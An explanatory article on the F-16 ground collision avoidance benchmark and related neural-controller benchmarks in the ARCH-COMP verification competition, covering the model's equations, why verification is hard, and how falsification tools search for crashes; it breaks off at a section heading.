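# The F-16 ground collision avoidance benchmark and the verification of neural flight controllers

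## What are these benchmarks, and which of them have a learned controller?

The F-16 ground collision avoidance benchmark is a computer model of a fighter aircraft diving at the ground, together with an automatic manoeuvre meant to pull it out of the dive in time. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and one outside co-author published it in 2018 as a test problem for verification software, which tries to prove mathematically that a system never does some forbidden thing. Developers of such software share test problems, called benchmarks, so that they can compare how different programs perform on the same task.

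The F-16 model is the best-known military benchmark of this kind. Five related aerospace benchmarks model a quadrotor, a simplified airplane, a rigid body turning in space, two aircraft on a collision course, and a spacecraft closing in on another. In those five, a neural network computes the commands or the advice to the pilot. A neural network is a function with many internal numbers, which training sets from data or by trial and error, instead of an engineer deriving them. The F-16 benchmark has no neural network and uses a classical controller of a kind that control engineers could have written decades ago.

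*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical starting state for the benchmark. The aircraft is at 3,600 feet, flying at 540 feet per second, with its nose 72 degrees below the horizon and its wings banked at 45 degrees. At that speed and angle, it would hit the ground in about seven seconds. After a short delay, the recovery logic rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal load of gravity) until the nose is above the horizon, and returns control to the pilot. Real F-16s carry a system with the same purpose, Auto GCAS, but the benchmark has no connection to its code or methods.

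The task in this benchmark is to determine whether the recovery works from every starting state in a given range. This is harder than checking a single dive, which takes one simulation.

To make that question precise takes a few terms. The *plant* is the physical system under control, written as differential equations; here it is the airframe and its engine. The *controller* reads the plant's state (speed, attitude, altitude and so on) and computes commands for it. Running together, each affecting the other, the two form the *closed loop*:

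dx/dt = f(x, u), with u = k(x)

Here x is the list of state variables, f the plant's equations of motion, u the commands and k the controller. If k is a neural network, the system is called a *neural network control system*. Because a digital controller acts at discrete times, most of these benchmarks assume *sample-and-hold*, meaning that the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. The interval is a tenth of a second for the quadrotor and one second for the spacecraft.

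The *initial set* is the range of starting states for which a claim is to hold. In the F-16 version that a yearly competition uses, as Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, define it, the aircraft starts with a roll angle between 36 and 51 degrees, a pitch between 63 and 72 degrees nose-down, and a yaw between −67.5 and −22.5 degrees. The *specification* is the exact requirement. For the F-16 it is that altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. Put together, the claim reads:

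for every start x(0) in the initial set, and every time t from 0 to 15 seconds, altitude(t) > 0

A benchmark can contain several *instances*, which are problems that differ in the controller, the initial set or the specification. For example, the model of two converging aircraft has four possible starting climb rates, and most tools analyze it under one or both of two simplified assumptions about how the pilot responds, which makes up to eight instances.

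### Why a million safe simulations are not a proof

Because the claim above begins with "for every", refuting it takes much less work than proving it. A single run in which the aircraft hits the ground refutes the claim, and the instance then counts as *falsified*. The instance counts as *verified* only if the tool proves the claim for the entire initial set. A tool that does neither reports *unknown*.

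"Unknown" is a common verdict, and it usually reflects a limit of the tool rather than a problem with the controller. Most verification tools for these systems compute a set of states that is guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach. This set, an *over-approximation*, is nearly always larger than the true one. If it stays clear of the ground, so does every real trajectory, and the proof is complete. If part of it lies below ground level, that part may contain only states the simulated aircraft can never reach. The tool cannot determine whether this is the case, so it returns "unknown" even though the controller may be safe.

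Simulation avoids this trouble, because every simulated run is one the model can (nearly) produce, but it cannot cover every initial state. The F-16 instance lets three angles vary, so a million simulations would cover a grid of 100 values per angle, spaced about 0.15 degrees apart in roll, 0.09 degrees in pitch and just under half a degree in yaw. Infinitely many initial states between the grid points would remain untested. The full F-16 model has 16 state variables, and if all of them varied, a million runs would not allow even three values for each, since 3 to the power of 16 is about 43 million.

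Random sampling gives a statistical answer. If a million independent random starts all end safely, then with 95 per cent confidence the unsafe share of the initial set, weighted by the sampling distribution, is below about three in a million. That would be good enough for many engineering purposes. But the unsafe states could be concentrated in one corner of the range, and a real aircraft might be in that corner far more often than the sampling distribution assumes.

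Heidlauf and colleagues write that for the simplest problem in their set, which concerns only the engine, sampling is likely insufficient to rule out violations "without further reasoning". If one could prove that runs starting close together stay close together, a finite number of simulations would cover the whole range of starting states, because each safe run would also establish that nearby runs are safe. This requires a usefully tight bound on how far runs diverge, which is hard to get for the F-16 model because the recovery logic switches abruptly between phases and the engine behaves differently once the throttle passes 70 per cent. Two nearly identical dives can therefore switch at different moments and drift apart.

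A simulated run that seems to violate the specification slightly might not do so in the exact mathematics, because a simulator advances in small time steps and rounds its numbers. Some tools guard against this error, including CORA, a verification program from the Technical University of Munich. CORA first simulates random runs, and when one violates the specification, it repeats that run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting the instance as falsified.

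A verified instance is a theorem about equations, and it covers only the stated initial set for the stated time. If the F-16 instance were verified, the theorem would not cover a dive that begins at a roll angle of 52 degrees, the sixteenth second, or a real aircraft whose aerodynamics differ from the model's.

### ARCH-COMP and its categories

Most of the comparable results on these models come from ARCH-COMP, a competition attached to the yearly workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches, as the F-16 does when its recovery logic goes from rolling to pulling up. The competition began in 2017 and has several categories, each with its own benchmarks and report.

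The category for learned controllers is called Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS). It started in 2019 with three tools and five benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) documents the eighth edition, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, all from university groups. In several cases, a tool's developers also run it and help write the report.

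The organisers call the competition friendly and do not rank the entrants, which is reasonable because participants agree on the benchmarks among themselves and any choice suits some tools better than others. A count of verified instances is therefore a poor way to rank the tools. Computing times have been easier to compare since 2023, because all AINNCS tools now run on the same server, whereas earlier entrants used their own machines.

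AINNCS has a sister competition, VNN-COMP, for verifying neural networks on their own. A typical VNN-COMP problem is to determine whether a network's output stays within a given range for all inputs in a given range, without considering the plant. In a closed loop, a controller's output changes the aircraft's state, the new state becomes the controller's next input, and a small error can grow or die away over fifty rounds. A network can therefore pass every check on its individual outputs and still fly an aircraft into the ground. This is why AINNCS problems cover the closed loop, and also why their networks are so much smaller than those in VNN-COMP. None of the networks in the 2026 edition has more than a thousand neurons (the network's elementary computing units) or more than five hidden layers (those between input and output).

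The F-16 model is in a different category, called *falsification*, where tools run simulations to search for a starting state, or a sequence of inputs over time, that breaks the specification. Most of them steer the search by a *robustness value*, a number that indicates how far a run is from a violation. For the F-16, one can think of it as the lowest altitude reached. A negative value means the specification is broken. Finding a violation settles the question, but a search that finds none does not verify the system. At most, it supports a probabilistic estimate of the kind that one of the entrants, Ψ-TaLiRo, can compute.

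Heidlauf and colleagues proposed the model as a verification challenge, asking whether recovery is guaranteed, but ARCH-COMP adopted it for falsification, in which tools search for crashes. A falsification tool needs only a program it can run, so it can handle the F-16's aerodynamics even though they come from interpolated tables. AINNCS problems, by contrast, consist of a plant described by differential equations and controlled by a feedforward neural network (one in which signals pass from input to output without internal loops), and the F-16 benchmark has no neural network.

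The falsification category includes both classical controllers and neural ones. Two of its other models use neural controllers, one to levitate a magnet and one to regulate a steam condenser. Tools that only run simulations can test a controller without analyzing what is inside it.

### Where the six models come from

The F-16's controller has two layers. An *inner loop* moves the control surfaces so that the aircraft follows commands such as "pull 5 g", and an *outer loop* decides what to command. For the inner loop, Heidlauf and colleagues used linear-quadratic regulators, a standard method in which the engineer approximates the aircraft's dynamics with linear equations near one steady flight condition, chooses weights for tracking error and control effort, and computes the feedback gains that minimise the weighted sum. The outer loop is a finite-state machine, a short list of phases with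 rules for moving from one to the next. A designer chose every number in it. The airframe model comes from a standard aerospace textbook.

The other five have more scattered origins, which can be traced through the citations in Sasaki and colleagues. The Quadrotor benchmark takes its equations from Randal Beard's 2008 technical report on quadrotor dynamics. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons controls the quadrotor, which must climb to a given altitude and stay there. The competition report does not describe how the network was trained.

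Amir Maleki and Chelsea Sidrane, then at Stanford University, wrote Airplane in 2020 for the second AINNCS edition, as part of a set of benchmarks that also included two pendulum models. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) explains that the pendulum networks were trained by *behaviour cloning*, in which an expert controller produces example trajectories and the network learns to reproduce the expert's commands. The airplane's network was trained in the same general way. For the pendulums, the expert was a linear-quadratic regulator or an iterative version of one. The Airplane model is greatly simplified. The mass, the three main moments of inertia and the strength of gravity are all set to 1, and the network directly commands forces and moments that already include all aerodynamic effects.

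Attitude Control concerns the orientation of a rigid body, such as a satellite. The plant comes from a 2004 paper by Stephen Prajna, Pablo Parrilo and Anders Rantzer on designing nonlinear controllers by convex optimisation. The benchmark's network was trained to imitate the controller from that paper.

VerticalCAS is a civil aviation benchmark based on a closed-loop variant of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision and advise them to climb or descend. The benchmark uses the version that Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer described in a 2019 paper on verifying systems with neural controllers. It has nine small networks and chooses among them based on the advice it gave one second earlier. The chosen network issues an advisory, and a human pilot carries it out. The model represents the pilot by a handful of permitted accelerations.

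In 2D Spacecraft Docking, one spacecraft approaches another in two dimensions. The equations are a linear approximation of relative orbital motion that W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire published in 1960. The control task comes from a 2022 collection of training environments for aerospace control by Umberto Ravaioli, Kerianne Hobbs and colleagues. Hobbs is a researcher at AFRL, so this model, like the F-16, comes from Air Force research. Its network learned by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error against a numerical reward. The competition's version differs from the published training procedure in that the network receives only the full position and velocity as input, and a smooth function limits its commands where the original cut them off sharply.

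| Model | Origin | State variables | Controller | ARCH-COMP category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | AFRL; Heidlauf and colleagues, 2018 | 16 | Classical: linear-quadratic regulators and a state machine | Falsification |
| Quadrotor | Academic; Beard, 2008 | 12 | Neural network, training method not stated | AINNCS |
| Airplane | Academic; Maleki and Sidrane, 2020 | 12 | Neural network that imitates an expert controller | AINNCS |
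| Attitude Control | Academic; Prajna, Parrilo and Rantzer, 2004 | 6 | Neural network that imitates a known nonlinear controller | AINNCS |
| VerticalCAS | Civil aviation; Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019 | 4 (three for the geometry, one for the previous advisory) | Nine neural networks that advise a pilot | AINNCS |
| 2D Spacecraft Docking | AFRL-related; Ravaioli and colleagues, 2022 | 4 | Neural network from reinforcement learning | AINNCS |

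Five of the six benchmarks have a learned controller, but the controllers were learned in different ways. The Airplane and Attitude Control networks are copies of existing controllers. A copy needs its own proof even if the original is sound, because it matches the original only approximately and any guarantee for the original covers only the original's commands. The docking network is the only one in the table that clearly learned its strategy by trial and error, and it has no trusted original to be compared with.

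The F-16 is the only one of the six benchmarks whose plant includes aerodynamics measured in a wind tunnel, and also the only one without a neural network. The learned controllers all act on much simpler plants, which consist of rigid bodies without air resistance, a few kinematic equations, or linear orbital motion. A proof about the Airplane benchmark is therefore not a proof about something like an F-16, and a search that failed to crash the F-16 model would provide no evidence about neural networks.

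### Is there a missile-guidance benchmark?

The other seven AINNCS benchmarks of 2026 are a car's adaptive cruise control, a cart on a spring, a simple steered car, a single pendulum, a double pendulum, a robot that drives around an obstacle, and a pole balanced on a cart.

No earlier edition had a model of missile guidance or a missile's autopilot either. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the five models in the first edition: the cruise control, the cart on a spring, the steered car, a different pole on a cart, and an abstract system with three variables. The 2020 edition dropped the pole on a cart and the abstract system, and added VerticalCAS, Airplane and the pendulums. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) lists the same models as in 2020. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and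 colleagues, 2022) adds Attitude Control, Quadrotor and Docking, for a total of ten, and *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) has the same ten. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) adds the robot and the present version of the pole on a cart, which brought the number to twelve. The list stayed the same in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) and in the 2026 edition. The eight editions have used fourteen models in all.

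The 2026 falsification category has no missile model either. Its benchmarks are the F-16, the magnet, the steam condenser, an automatic gearbox, an engine's fuel control, a line of cars following one another, a pacemaker and a group of synthetic models.

The AINNCS participants choose their benchmarks in an online forum that anyone may join, so the list shows what tool builders have proposed and could agree on, and is not a survey of the field. The lack of a missile benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the published literature on neural guidance, and no evidence about unpublished work by armed forces or their contractors. The benchmark closest to missile guidance is probably the docking model, in which a vehicle steers itself towards a target under its own thrust, but its specification is a speed limit that falls as the vehicle nears the target.

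## What is in the F-16 ground collision avoidance model?

The F-16 model has 16 variables that change over time. Thirteen describe the aircraft and its engine, and three belong to the controller. The model is unusually detailed for a verification benchmark. Heidlauf and colleagues point out that earlier verification work often treated aircraft as points moving along simple curves. But on the project page of the simulation code, *AeroBenchVV*, the developers call their models "still very simple" compared with those that engineers use in practice.

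### The aircraft and its engine

Twelve variables describe the state of a rigid aircraft that moves and turns freely in three dimensions. Three give its velocity: airspeed, angle of attack (how far the nose points above the oncoming air) and sideslip (how far the air comes from one side). Roll, pitch and yaw give its orientation, and three more variables give its rotation rates. The last three are its position north, its position east and its altitude. The model adds a thirteenth variable for engine power, which follows the throttle with a lag.

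The model computes each aerodynamic force as

force = ½ρV² · S · C

where ρ is the density of the air, V the air speed, S the wing area and C a coefficient. There are six coefficients, three for forces and three for turning moments (whose formulas also contain a length). They depend on the angle of attack, the sideslip, the rotation rates and the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Much of what makes the model hard to analyse is in these coefficients.

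Three of the 16 variables, north position, east position and yaw, do not affect altitude. The two positions affect no other variable, because the model assumes a flat earth and still air, and yaw affects only the positions. The inner loop does not use yaw, and the recovery logic, as Heidlauf and colleagues describe it, depends only on roll and pitch. Two dives that differ only in starting yaw therefore lose height in the same way. In effect, the ARCH-COMP version has two angles to explore instead of three, so a million simulations could cover 1,000 values of each instead of 100.

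### The two layers of the controller

The F-16's designers made the aircraft slightly unstable so that it could turn more sharply. Without a controller, a small disturbance grows into large oscillations, so the pilot commands an acceleration or a roll rate and software moves the control surfaces. In the benchmark, two linear-quadratic regulators move them. One uses the elevator to control up-and-down motion, and the other uses the ailerons and rudder to control rolling and sideways motion. Heidlauf and colleagues designed the regulators separately because the two kinds of motion barely affect each other near steady level flight.

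Together the regulators follow three commands: upward acceleration, roll rate, and the sum of sideways acceleration and yaw rate. That sum stays at zero in all standard manoeuvres, since pilots dislike being pushed sideways. For each command the controller also adds up the error over time, so a small persistent error eventually produces a large correction. These three running totals, called integrators, increase the number of variables from 13 to 16.

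The numbers are in the code. *Adaptation of F16 model*, a copy of the benchmark's Python version at the University of Illinois, contains this rule for the elevator (rounded here):

elevator = −0.75 + 157 (α − α₀) + 31 Q + 39 ∫ (N − N_cmd) dt

The elevator angle is in degrees, α is the angle of attack in radians, α₀ is its value in steady flight, Q is the pitch rate in radians per second, and N is the upward acceleration in g. A negative elevator angle raises the nose. If the aircraft pulls fewer g than commanded, the integral falls and the elevator keeps moving in the nose-up direction until the acceleration matches the command.

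All these gains come from a single steady flight condition, or trim point, of 502 feet per second at 1,000 feet with the throttle at about 14 per cent. Engineers normally repeat the design at many speeds and altitudes and interpolate between the results, which is called gain scheduling, but Heidlauf and colleagues left it out for simplicity. This probably matters little at the start of the standard dive, at 540 feet per second, but control surfaces exert more force as airspeed rises. At 650 feet per second, the same elevator movement has about 1.7 times its effect at the trim point, and the gains do not change to compensate.

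The outer loop follows a fixed sequence of delay, roll and pull-up, with no continuous calculation of this kind. It also has no logic for detecting an imminent collision. Heidlauf and colleagues suggest detection as a further problem for verification researchers, who could compute the boundary between states from which the recovery works and states from which it fails. An aircraft could then start the recovery just before crossing that boundary.

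### What makes the equations hard for proof tools

The aerodynamic coefficients were measured, not derived from the shape of the aircraft. *A Collection of Nonlinear Aircraft Simulations in MATLAB* (Garza and Morelli, 2003) documents the same underlying F-16 model for NASA and traces the data to low-speed wind-tunnel tests of a 16 per cent scale model. The static tables cover angles of attack from −10 to 45 degrees and sideslip angles from −30 to 30 degrees.

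One version of the benchmark, the Stevens model, looks up these tables directly and interpolates linearly between entries, which are 5 degrees of angle of attack apart. This puts a kink in the curves at every entry. For example, the coefficient for vertical force changes by 0.068 per degree just below zero angle of attack and by 0.063 per degree just above it. Kinks cause little trouble in simulation, but many proof tools approximate the equations locally and bound the error using derivatives, which don't exist at a kink. If the set of possible states straddles a kink, the tool has to divide the set or use a bound loose enough for both sides. The tables suggest that a 5-g pull-up at 540 feet per second needs an angle of attack of roughly 14 degrees, so the aircraft crosses the kinks at 5 and 10 degrees on the way.

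The other version, the Morelli model, replaces the main tables with polynomials that Eugene Morelli fitted to the same kind of data in 1998. The polynomials contain powers of the angle of attack up to the fifth, and they are smooth, which suits proof tools better. In the Illinois copy, this version still uses tables for the engine's thrust and the aerodynamic damping, which is the air's resistance to rotation.

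That copy also appears to count damping twice. The polynomials already include it, but the program adds the tabulated damping as well. At zero angle of attack, each source gives a pitch-damping coefficient of about −5.2, so the polynomial aircraft resists pitching about twice as strongly as the tabular one. A proof about one version would not automatically hold for the other. The same is true across releases because, according to the project page, later ones contain changes that may break compatibility with the original.

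The engine adds real discontinuities. The paper puts the start of the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, at 70 per cent throttle. The code, like Garza and Morelli's equations, puts it at 77 per cent, where commanded power reaches 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Above that point, commanded power rises more than three times as fast with throttle. The lag in the engine's response also changes when actual power reaches 50. At full throttle, the growth rate of power jumps there from about 10 units per second to 250, although power itself is continuous. A tool whose set of states includes power values of both 49 and 51 has to allow for both rates.

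The atmosphere model has a similar but much smaller break. Temperature falls steadily with altitude up to 35,000 feet in the code (the paper gives about 36,000) and is constant above that. Temperature affects the speed of sound, which in turn affects thrust. A dive that begins at 3,600 feet never gets near this break, but some of the engine tests do.

Another difficulty comes from the coordinates. The model computes forces relative to the aircraft's body, while the specification concerns height above the ground, and converting one to the other takes sines and cosines of roll and pitch. The equation for yaw also contains a division:

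rate of yaw = (Q sin φ + R cos φ) / cos θ

Here φ is roll, θ is pitch, and Q and R are the pitch and yaw rates measured in the aircraft's own axes. At a pitch of −90 degrees, with the nose straight down, the divisor is zero. Nothing unusual happens to a real aircraft at this angle, except that roll and yaw describe the same rotation. But a proof tool that divides by a range containing zero gets an infinite range. Garza and Morelli's simulation avoids the problem by skipping from 89.99 to 90.01 degrees, a safeguard the Illinois copy lacks. Skipping these angles works for a single simulated flight but is little help to someone who needs a bound on every flight.

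The controller also adds breaks by limiting elevator commands to 25 degrees, aileron commands to 21.5 and rudder commands to 30. Because similar dives switch from rolling to pulling up at different moments, the tool must follow aircraft in both phases at once.

### Three levels of difficulty

Heidlauf and colleagues did not expect anyone to start with all 16 variables, so they proposed three levels.

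The easy level has two variables, air speed and engine power. A simple controller sets the throttle in proportion to the difference between the target speed and the actual speed. To meet the specification, the aircraft must get within 5 per cent of the target speed within 60 seconds. There are eight cases, 1A to 1H. In case 1A the aircraft starts at 10,000 feet and 1,000 feet per second, with a target between 1,200 and 1,220 feet per second.

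These cases are easy to compute but physically odd. The speed of sound at 10,000 feet is about 1,080 feet per second, so the target in case 1A is supersonic. In case 1E, at 20,000 feet, the target is more than twice the speed of sound. Garza and Morelli restrict their simulations to subsonic flight, and the thrust tables end at Mach 1, the speed of sound. Above Mach 1, the code extrapolates linearly from the last segment of the table. The aerodynamic coefficients do not depend on Mach number, so the model lacks the rise in drag that real aircraft meet near the speed of sound. The paper's simulation of case 1E satisfies the specification, but a proof for that case would rely on extrapolated thrust values.

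At the medium level, seven variables describe an aircraft that climbs, descends and pitches without rolling or turning. The main specification is that the pilot feels between −2 and 9 g. Acceleration outside that range may damage the airframe. High positive g drains blood from the pilot's brain and can cause unconsciousness, while high negative g pushes blood into the head. Pilots tolerate negative g so poorly that they often roll upside down and pull back on the stick when they want to descend quickly.

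At the medium level, the controller steers towards a set altitude. Most of the altitude-hold cases involve a descent of 50 to 100 feet, and some add uncertainty about the initial angle of attack and pitch rate. If the target is too far from the starting altitude, the controller reacts too sharply. In one simulation that Heidlauf and colleagues plot, the acceleration falls below −2 g after half a second. Violations can therefore occur without a dive towards the ground.

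The hard level is the full 16-variable model. Cases 3A to 3P repeat the earlier tests, and 3Q to 3Z are the ten ground-collision cases. The main requirement is that altitude never falls below zero, and further limits ensure the aircraft stays where the model is valid. Unless otherwise specified, the aircraft starts in the default dive, at 540 feet per second.

| Case | Altitude (ft) | Roll (degrees) | Pitch (degrees) | Centre of gravity | Aerodynamic coefficients |
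|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q | 3,600 to 3,700 | 45 | −72 | ±5% | nominal |
| 3R | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0 to 45 | −72 | ±5% | nominal |
| 3S | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0 to 45 | −108 to −72 | ±5% | nominal |
| 3T | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0 to 45 | −108 to −72 | ±25% | nominal |
| 3U | 3,600 | 45 | −72 | ±5% | all six ±40% |
| 3V | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0 to 45 | −72 | ±5% | all six ±40% |
| 3W | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0 to 45 | −108 to −72 | ±5% | all six ±40% |
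| 3X | 3,600 | 45 | −72 | nominal | all six ±40% |
| 3Y | 3,600 | 45 | −72 | nominal | all six ±45% |
| 3Z | 3,600 | 45 | −72 | nominal | three moments ±55% |

The nominal centre of gravity lies at 35 per cent of the wing's average front-to-back length of 11.3 feet. If the percentages in the table scale the 35 per cent figure, a change of 5 per cent moves the centre of gravity by about 2.4 inches and a change of 25 per cent moves it by about a foot. Moving it back makes the aircraft less stable than the one the regulator was designed for, because extra lift then tends to push the nose up, which raises the angle of attack and creates still more lift.

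The changes to the coefficients represent uncertainty in the measurements and in what the aircraft is carrying. They also greatly increase the number of simulations needed for an exhaustive search. Case 3W leaves ten quantities uncertain, so testing every combination of just four values of each would take about a million simulations.

Cases 3S, 3T and 3W include a pitch of −90 degrees, where the yaw equation divides by zero, so a tool could fail on them because of the coordinates alone. They are also physically harder, because at a pitch of −108 degrees the nose is 18 degrees past straight down and the aircraft is partly upside down.

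These cases are probably not all safe. According to *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023), which adds a learned controller to the model, the original controller cannot keep the aircraft safe over the cases' full range of starting conditions. If so, at least one case includes a starting condition that leads to a crash, and no tool could verify that case as safe.

### The default dive by hand

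A short calculation shows how much room the recovery has. At 540 feet per second and 72 degrees nose-down, the aircraft loses height at

540 × sin 72° ≈ 514 feet per second

and would cover the 3,600 feet to the ground in about 7.0 seconds. Part of that height has to go to the pull-up. Let γ be the angle of the flight path, negative when the aircraft descends, and let n be the load factor, the number of g that the pilot feels (1 in level flight). If the wings are level and the speed V is constant, then

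V dγ/dt = g (n − cos γ)

dh/dt = V sin γ

The first equation gives the rate at which the flight path bends upwards, and the second gives the change in altitude h. Dividing the second by the first and integrating from −72 degrees to level flight gives

height lost = (V²/g) ln[(n − cos 72°) / (n − 1)]

With n = 5, V²/g is about 9,060 feet and the logarithm is about 0.159, so the pull-up takes about 1,440 feet of altitude and about five seconds. That leaves 2,160 feet for the delay and the roll, which the aircraft descends in about 4.2 seconds at 514 feet per second. Rolling through 45 degrees should take much less time than that (half a second at 90 degrees per second, for example), so the default dive looks recoverable if the delay is short.

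This estimate is too high because it assumes constant speed. In a 72-degree dive, gravity accelerates the aircraft by about 31 feet per second every second. According to the model's tables, thrust and drag nearly cancel at the default start, so little offsets this acceleration before the pull-up. The height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. Including the acceleration during the delay and the roll, but holding speed constant through the pull-up, reduces the margin from 4.2 to about 2.9 seconds. Constant speed is a more reasonable assumption during the pull-up because drag is much higher at a large angle of attack.

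The formula also ignores any bending of the flight path during the roll and the time the aircraft takes to build up to 5 g. The aircraft loses more than 500 feet for every second of delay at the start. The formula covers the descent until the flight path is level, whereas the outer loop's rule, as the paper words it, refers to the nose. At 5 g the nose points well above the flight path, so the aircraft may still be descending when the nose crosses the horizon.

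The aircraft may have more time, because the Illinois copy measures upward acceleration from a baseline of zero in level flight, where a pilot feels 1 g. If the outer loop sends a command of 5, the pilot feels 6 g. The pull-up then takes about 1,170 feet at constant speed, and 4.7 seconds remain instead of 4.2. The same offset would shift the −2 and 9 g limits wherever a program checks them against this measure.

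From a pitch of −108 degrees, if the controller levels the wings in the model's own coordinates, the aircraft has to pull through 108 degrees instead of 72. By the formula, that pull uses about 2,570 feet of altitude and leaves only 2.0 seconds for the roll, even at constant speed. Researchers searching for crashes can also start the aircraft lower. In *Examples*, the documentation for the search program PSY-TaLiRo, the aircraft starts at 2,330 feet with the roll phase already active, which leaves about 1.7 seconds for the roll by the same formula.

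### What the model leaves out

The benchmark does not model sensors, so the controller knows every variable exactly and without delay. It does not model actuators either, so the control surfaces move instantly to their commanded positions. This is a significant simplification for a fast manoeuvre. If the command suddenly rises by 5 g, the integral term in the elevator rule could by itself drive the elevator to its 25-degree limit in about an eighth of a second, although the other terms would slow it down. Heidlauf and colleagues list sensor and actuator models as possible additions.

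The ground is a flat plane at altitude zero, so the aircraft needs no terrain map. Garza and Morelli list further assumptions behind the equations: the air is still, the airframe does not bend, and fuel does not slosh in the tanks. The wind-tunnel model carried no external stores such as bombs or fuel tanks. The real wing has flaps along its leading edge, but the simulation has no separate control for them.

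The benchmark shares no code or methods with the real Auto GCAS that F-16 pilots rely on, so a simulated crash is not evidence of a fault in that system.

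## What has the search for crashes in the F-16 benchmark found?

Search tools have found starting states from which the simulated F-16 hits the ground. In each ARCH-COMP edition from 2024 to 2026, at least four search methods found a crash in all ten of their trials. If those results are right, the recovery fails from some starting states in the competition's range, and the instance counts as falsified. Another method, Part-X, found no crash and estimated the share of starting states that lead to one at zero, but most of the evidence contradicts that estimate.

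### How the search works

In the competition's version, the unknowns are the roll, pitch and yaw at the start. There is no pilot input and no random disturbance, so these three angles determine the whole flight. A search tool goes through four steps:

1. Choose a starting roll, pitch and yaw within the permitted ranges.
2. Simulate 15 seconds of flight.
3. Record the lowest altitude, which serves as the robustness value: ρ(roll, pitch, yaw) = min altitude(t) for t from 0 to 15 seconds.
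4. If ρ is zero or less, stop, because this start leads to a crash. Otherwise choose another start, usually with the help of the values recorded so far, and go back to step 2.

Each search is limited to a fixed number of simulations. Most tools make some random choices, so each tool repeats the search several times. The organisers publish the number of successful searches and the average number of simulations those searches needed.

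The lowest altitude is more useful to a search tool than a record of "crash" or "no crash", which can't guide the search until the first crash. If a dive bottoms out at 50 feet, the tool can try similar starts, and if it bottoms out at 800 feet, the tool can look elsewhere. The lowest altitude should be a good guide on this benchmark, because a steeper dive loses height faster and needs a longer pull-up, and a larger bank takes longer to level. The most dangerous start is therefore probably at one edge of the range, where the roll is 51 degrees and the nose is 72 degrees down. Yaw doesn't affect the height lost, but a search tool starts without that information.

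### How the tools choose the next start

Uniform random search does not use the recorded altitudes. If a share p of all starting states leads to a crash, the search needs 1/p simulations on average to find one, so it is slow when crashes are rare. But if N random runs are all safe, p is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a *Gaussian process*, to the altitudes recorded so far. For every untried start x, the model gives a predicted lowest altitude m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) that expresses how unsure the prediction is. A common rule is to simulate next the start that minimises

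m(x) − κ · s(x)

where κ is a positive number. The rule favours starts where the model predicts a low altitude and starts about which it knows little. The competition entry of this type is ConBO-LS, which belongs to Ψ-TaLiRo, a toolbox from Arizona State University. It samples 100 starts before it begins to choose them one at a time.

Other tools build a *surrogate*, a faster approximation of the simulator, and search that instead. ARIsTEO fits a simple model that predicts the next output from the last few inputs and outputs. It searches this surrogate for a failure, then replays that failure in the original model. If the original does not fail, ARIsTEO refits the surrogate and tries again. It is designed for models that take hours to simulate once. FlexiFal uses a decision tree that predicts the robustness value directly from the starting state and the inputs, and looks for branches where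 the prediction is negative.

FReaK, published in 2024 by F-16 benchmark co-author Stanley Bak and colleagues, is the most elaborate of the surrogate methods. It computes up to 20 additional functions of the state, chosen so that their values evolve nearly linearly, a technique known as Koopman linearisation. Sets of reachable states are much easier to compute for linear systems. FReaK computes such a set for its surrogate and uses an optimisation program to find the trajectory that comes closest to breaking the requirement. It then simulates the original model from the same starting state and, if the requirement holds, refits the surrogate with the new data. The calculation resembles a proof method, but a safe surrogate would not prove that the F-16 is safe, because the surrogate only approximates it.

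ATheNA guides its search by averaging the usual robustness value with a score written by an engineer, weighting the two equally for the F-16. The hand-written score rewards a large initial roll and a steep initial dive, so it steers the search towards the corner described above. In the 2026 report, Khandait and colleagues explain that ATheNA's developers obtained these scores by "reverse-engineering the model". The number of simulations that ATheNA needs therefore doesn't include the work of designing the score.

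### The results from 2019

Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, gave each tool 50 trials of up to 300 simulations. Three of the tools in that edition could handle the F-16. S-TaLiRo, the MATLAB predecessor of Ψ-TaLiRo, found a crash in 7 trials, after 128 simulations on average. Breach found a crash in one trial, on simulation 297, and FalStar found none.

The version of FalStar used on the F-16 picked its starts uniformly at random. It found no crash in 50 trials of 300 simulations, or 15,000 starts, so at most about 0.02 per cent of starts led to one. At that rate, a trial of 300 random starts would succeed at most 6 per cent of the time. S-TaLiRo succeeded 14 per cent of the time, so the altitude hints probably helped it. One success in 50 trials could be due to chance.

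Breach normally simulates the extreme values of its inputs first, then scattered samples, and then tries to improve on the best starting points found. If it did this with the three angles, its first eight simulations were the eight corners of the range, and none of them crashed. This is odd, because the steepest and most banked corner should be the worst if the only danger is running out of height.

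The 2019 range had pitch angles from 90 to 97.2 degrees nose-down. At 90 degrees, the model's equations for roll and yaw divide by zero, so a simulated crash near that angle could be a numerical error caused by the choice of coordinates. Ernst and colleagues give no starting states that would settle this, and they concede that the planned cross-checking of results was not systematic.

### Why the later results are not comparable

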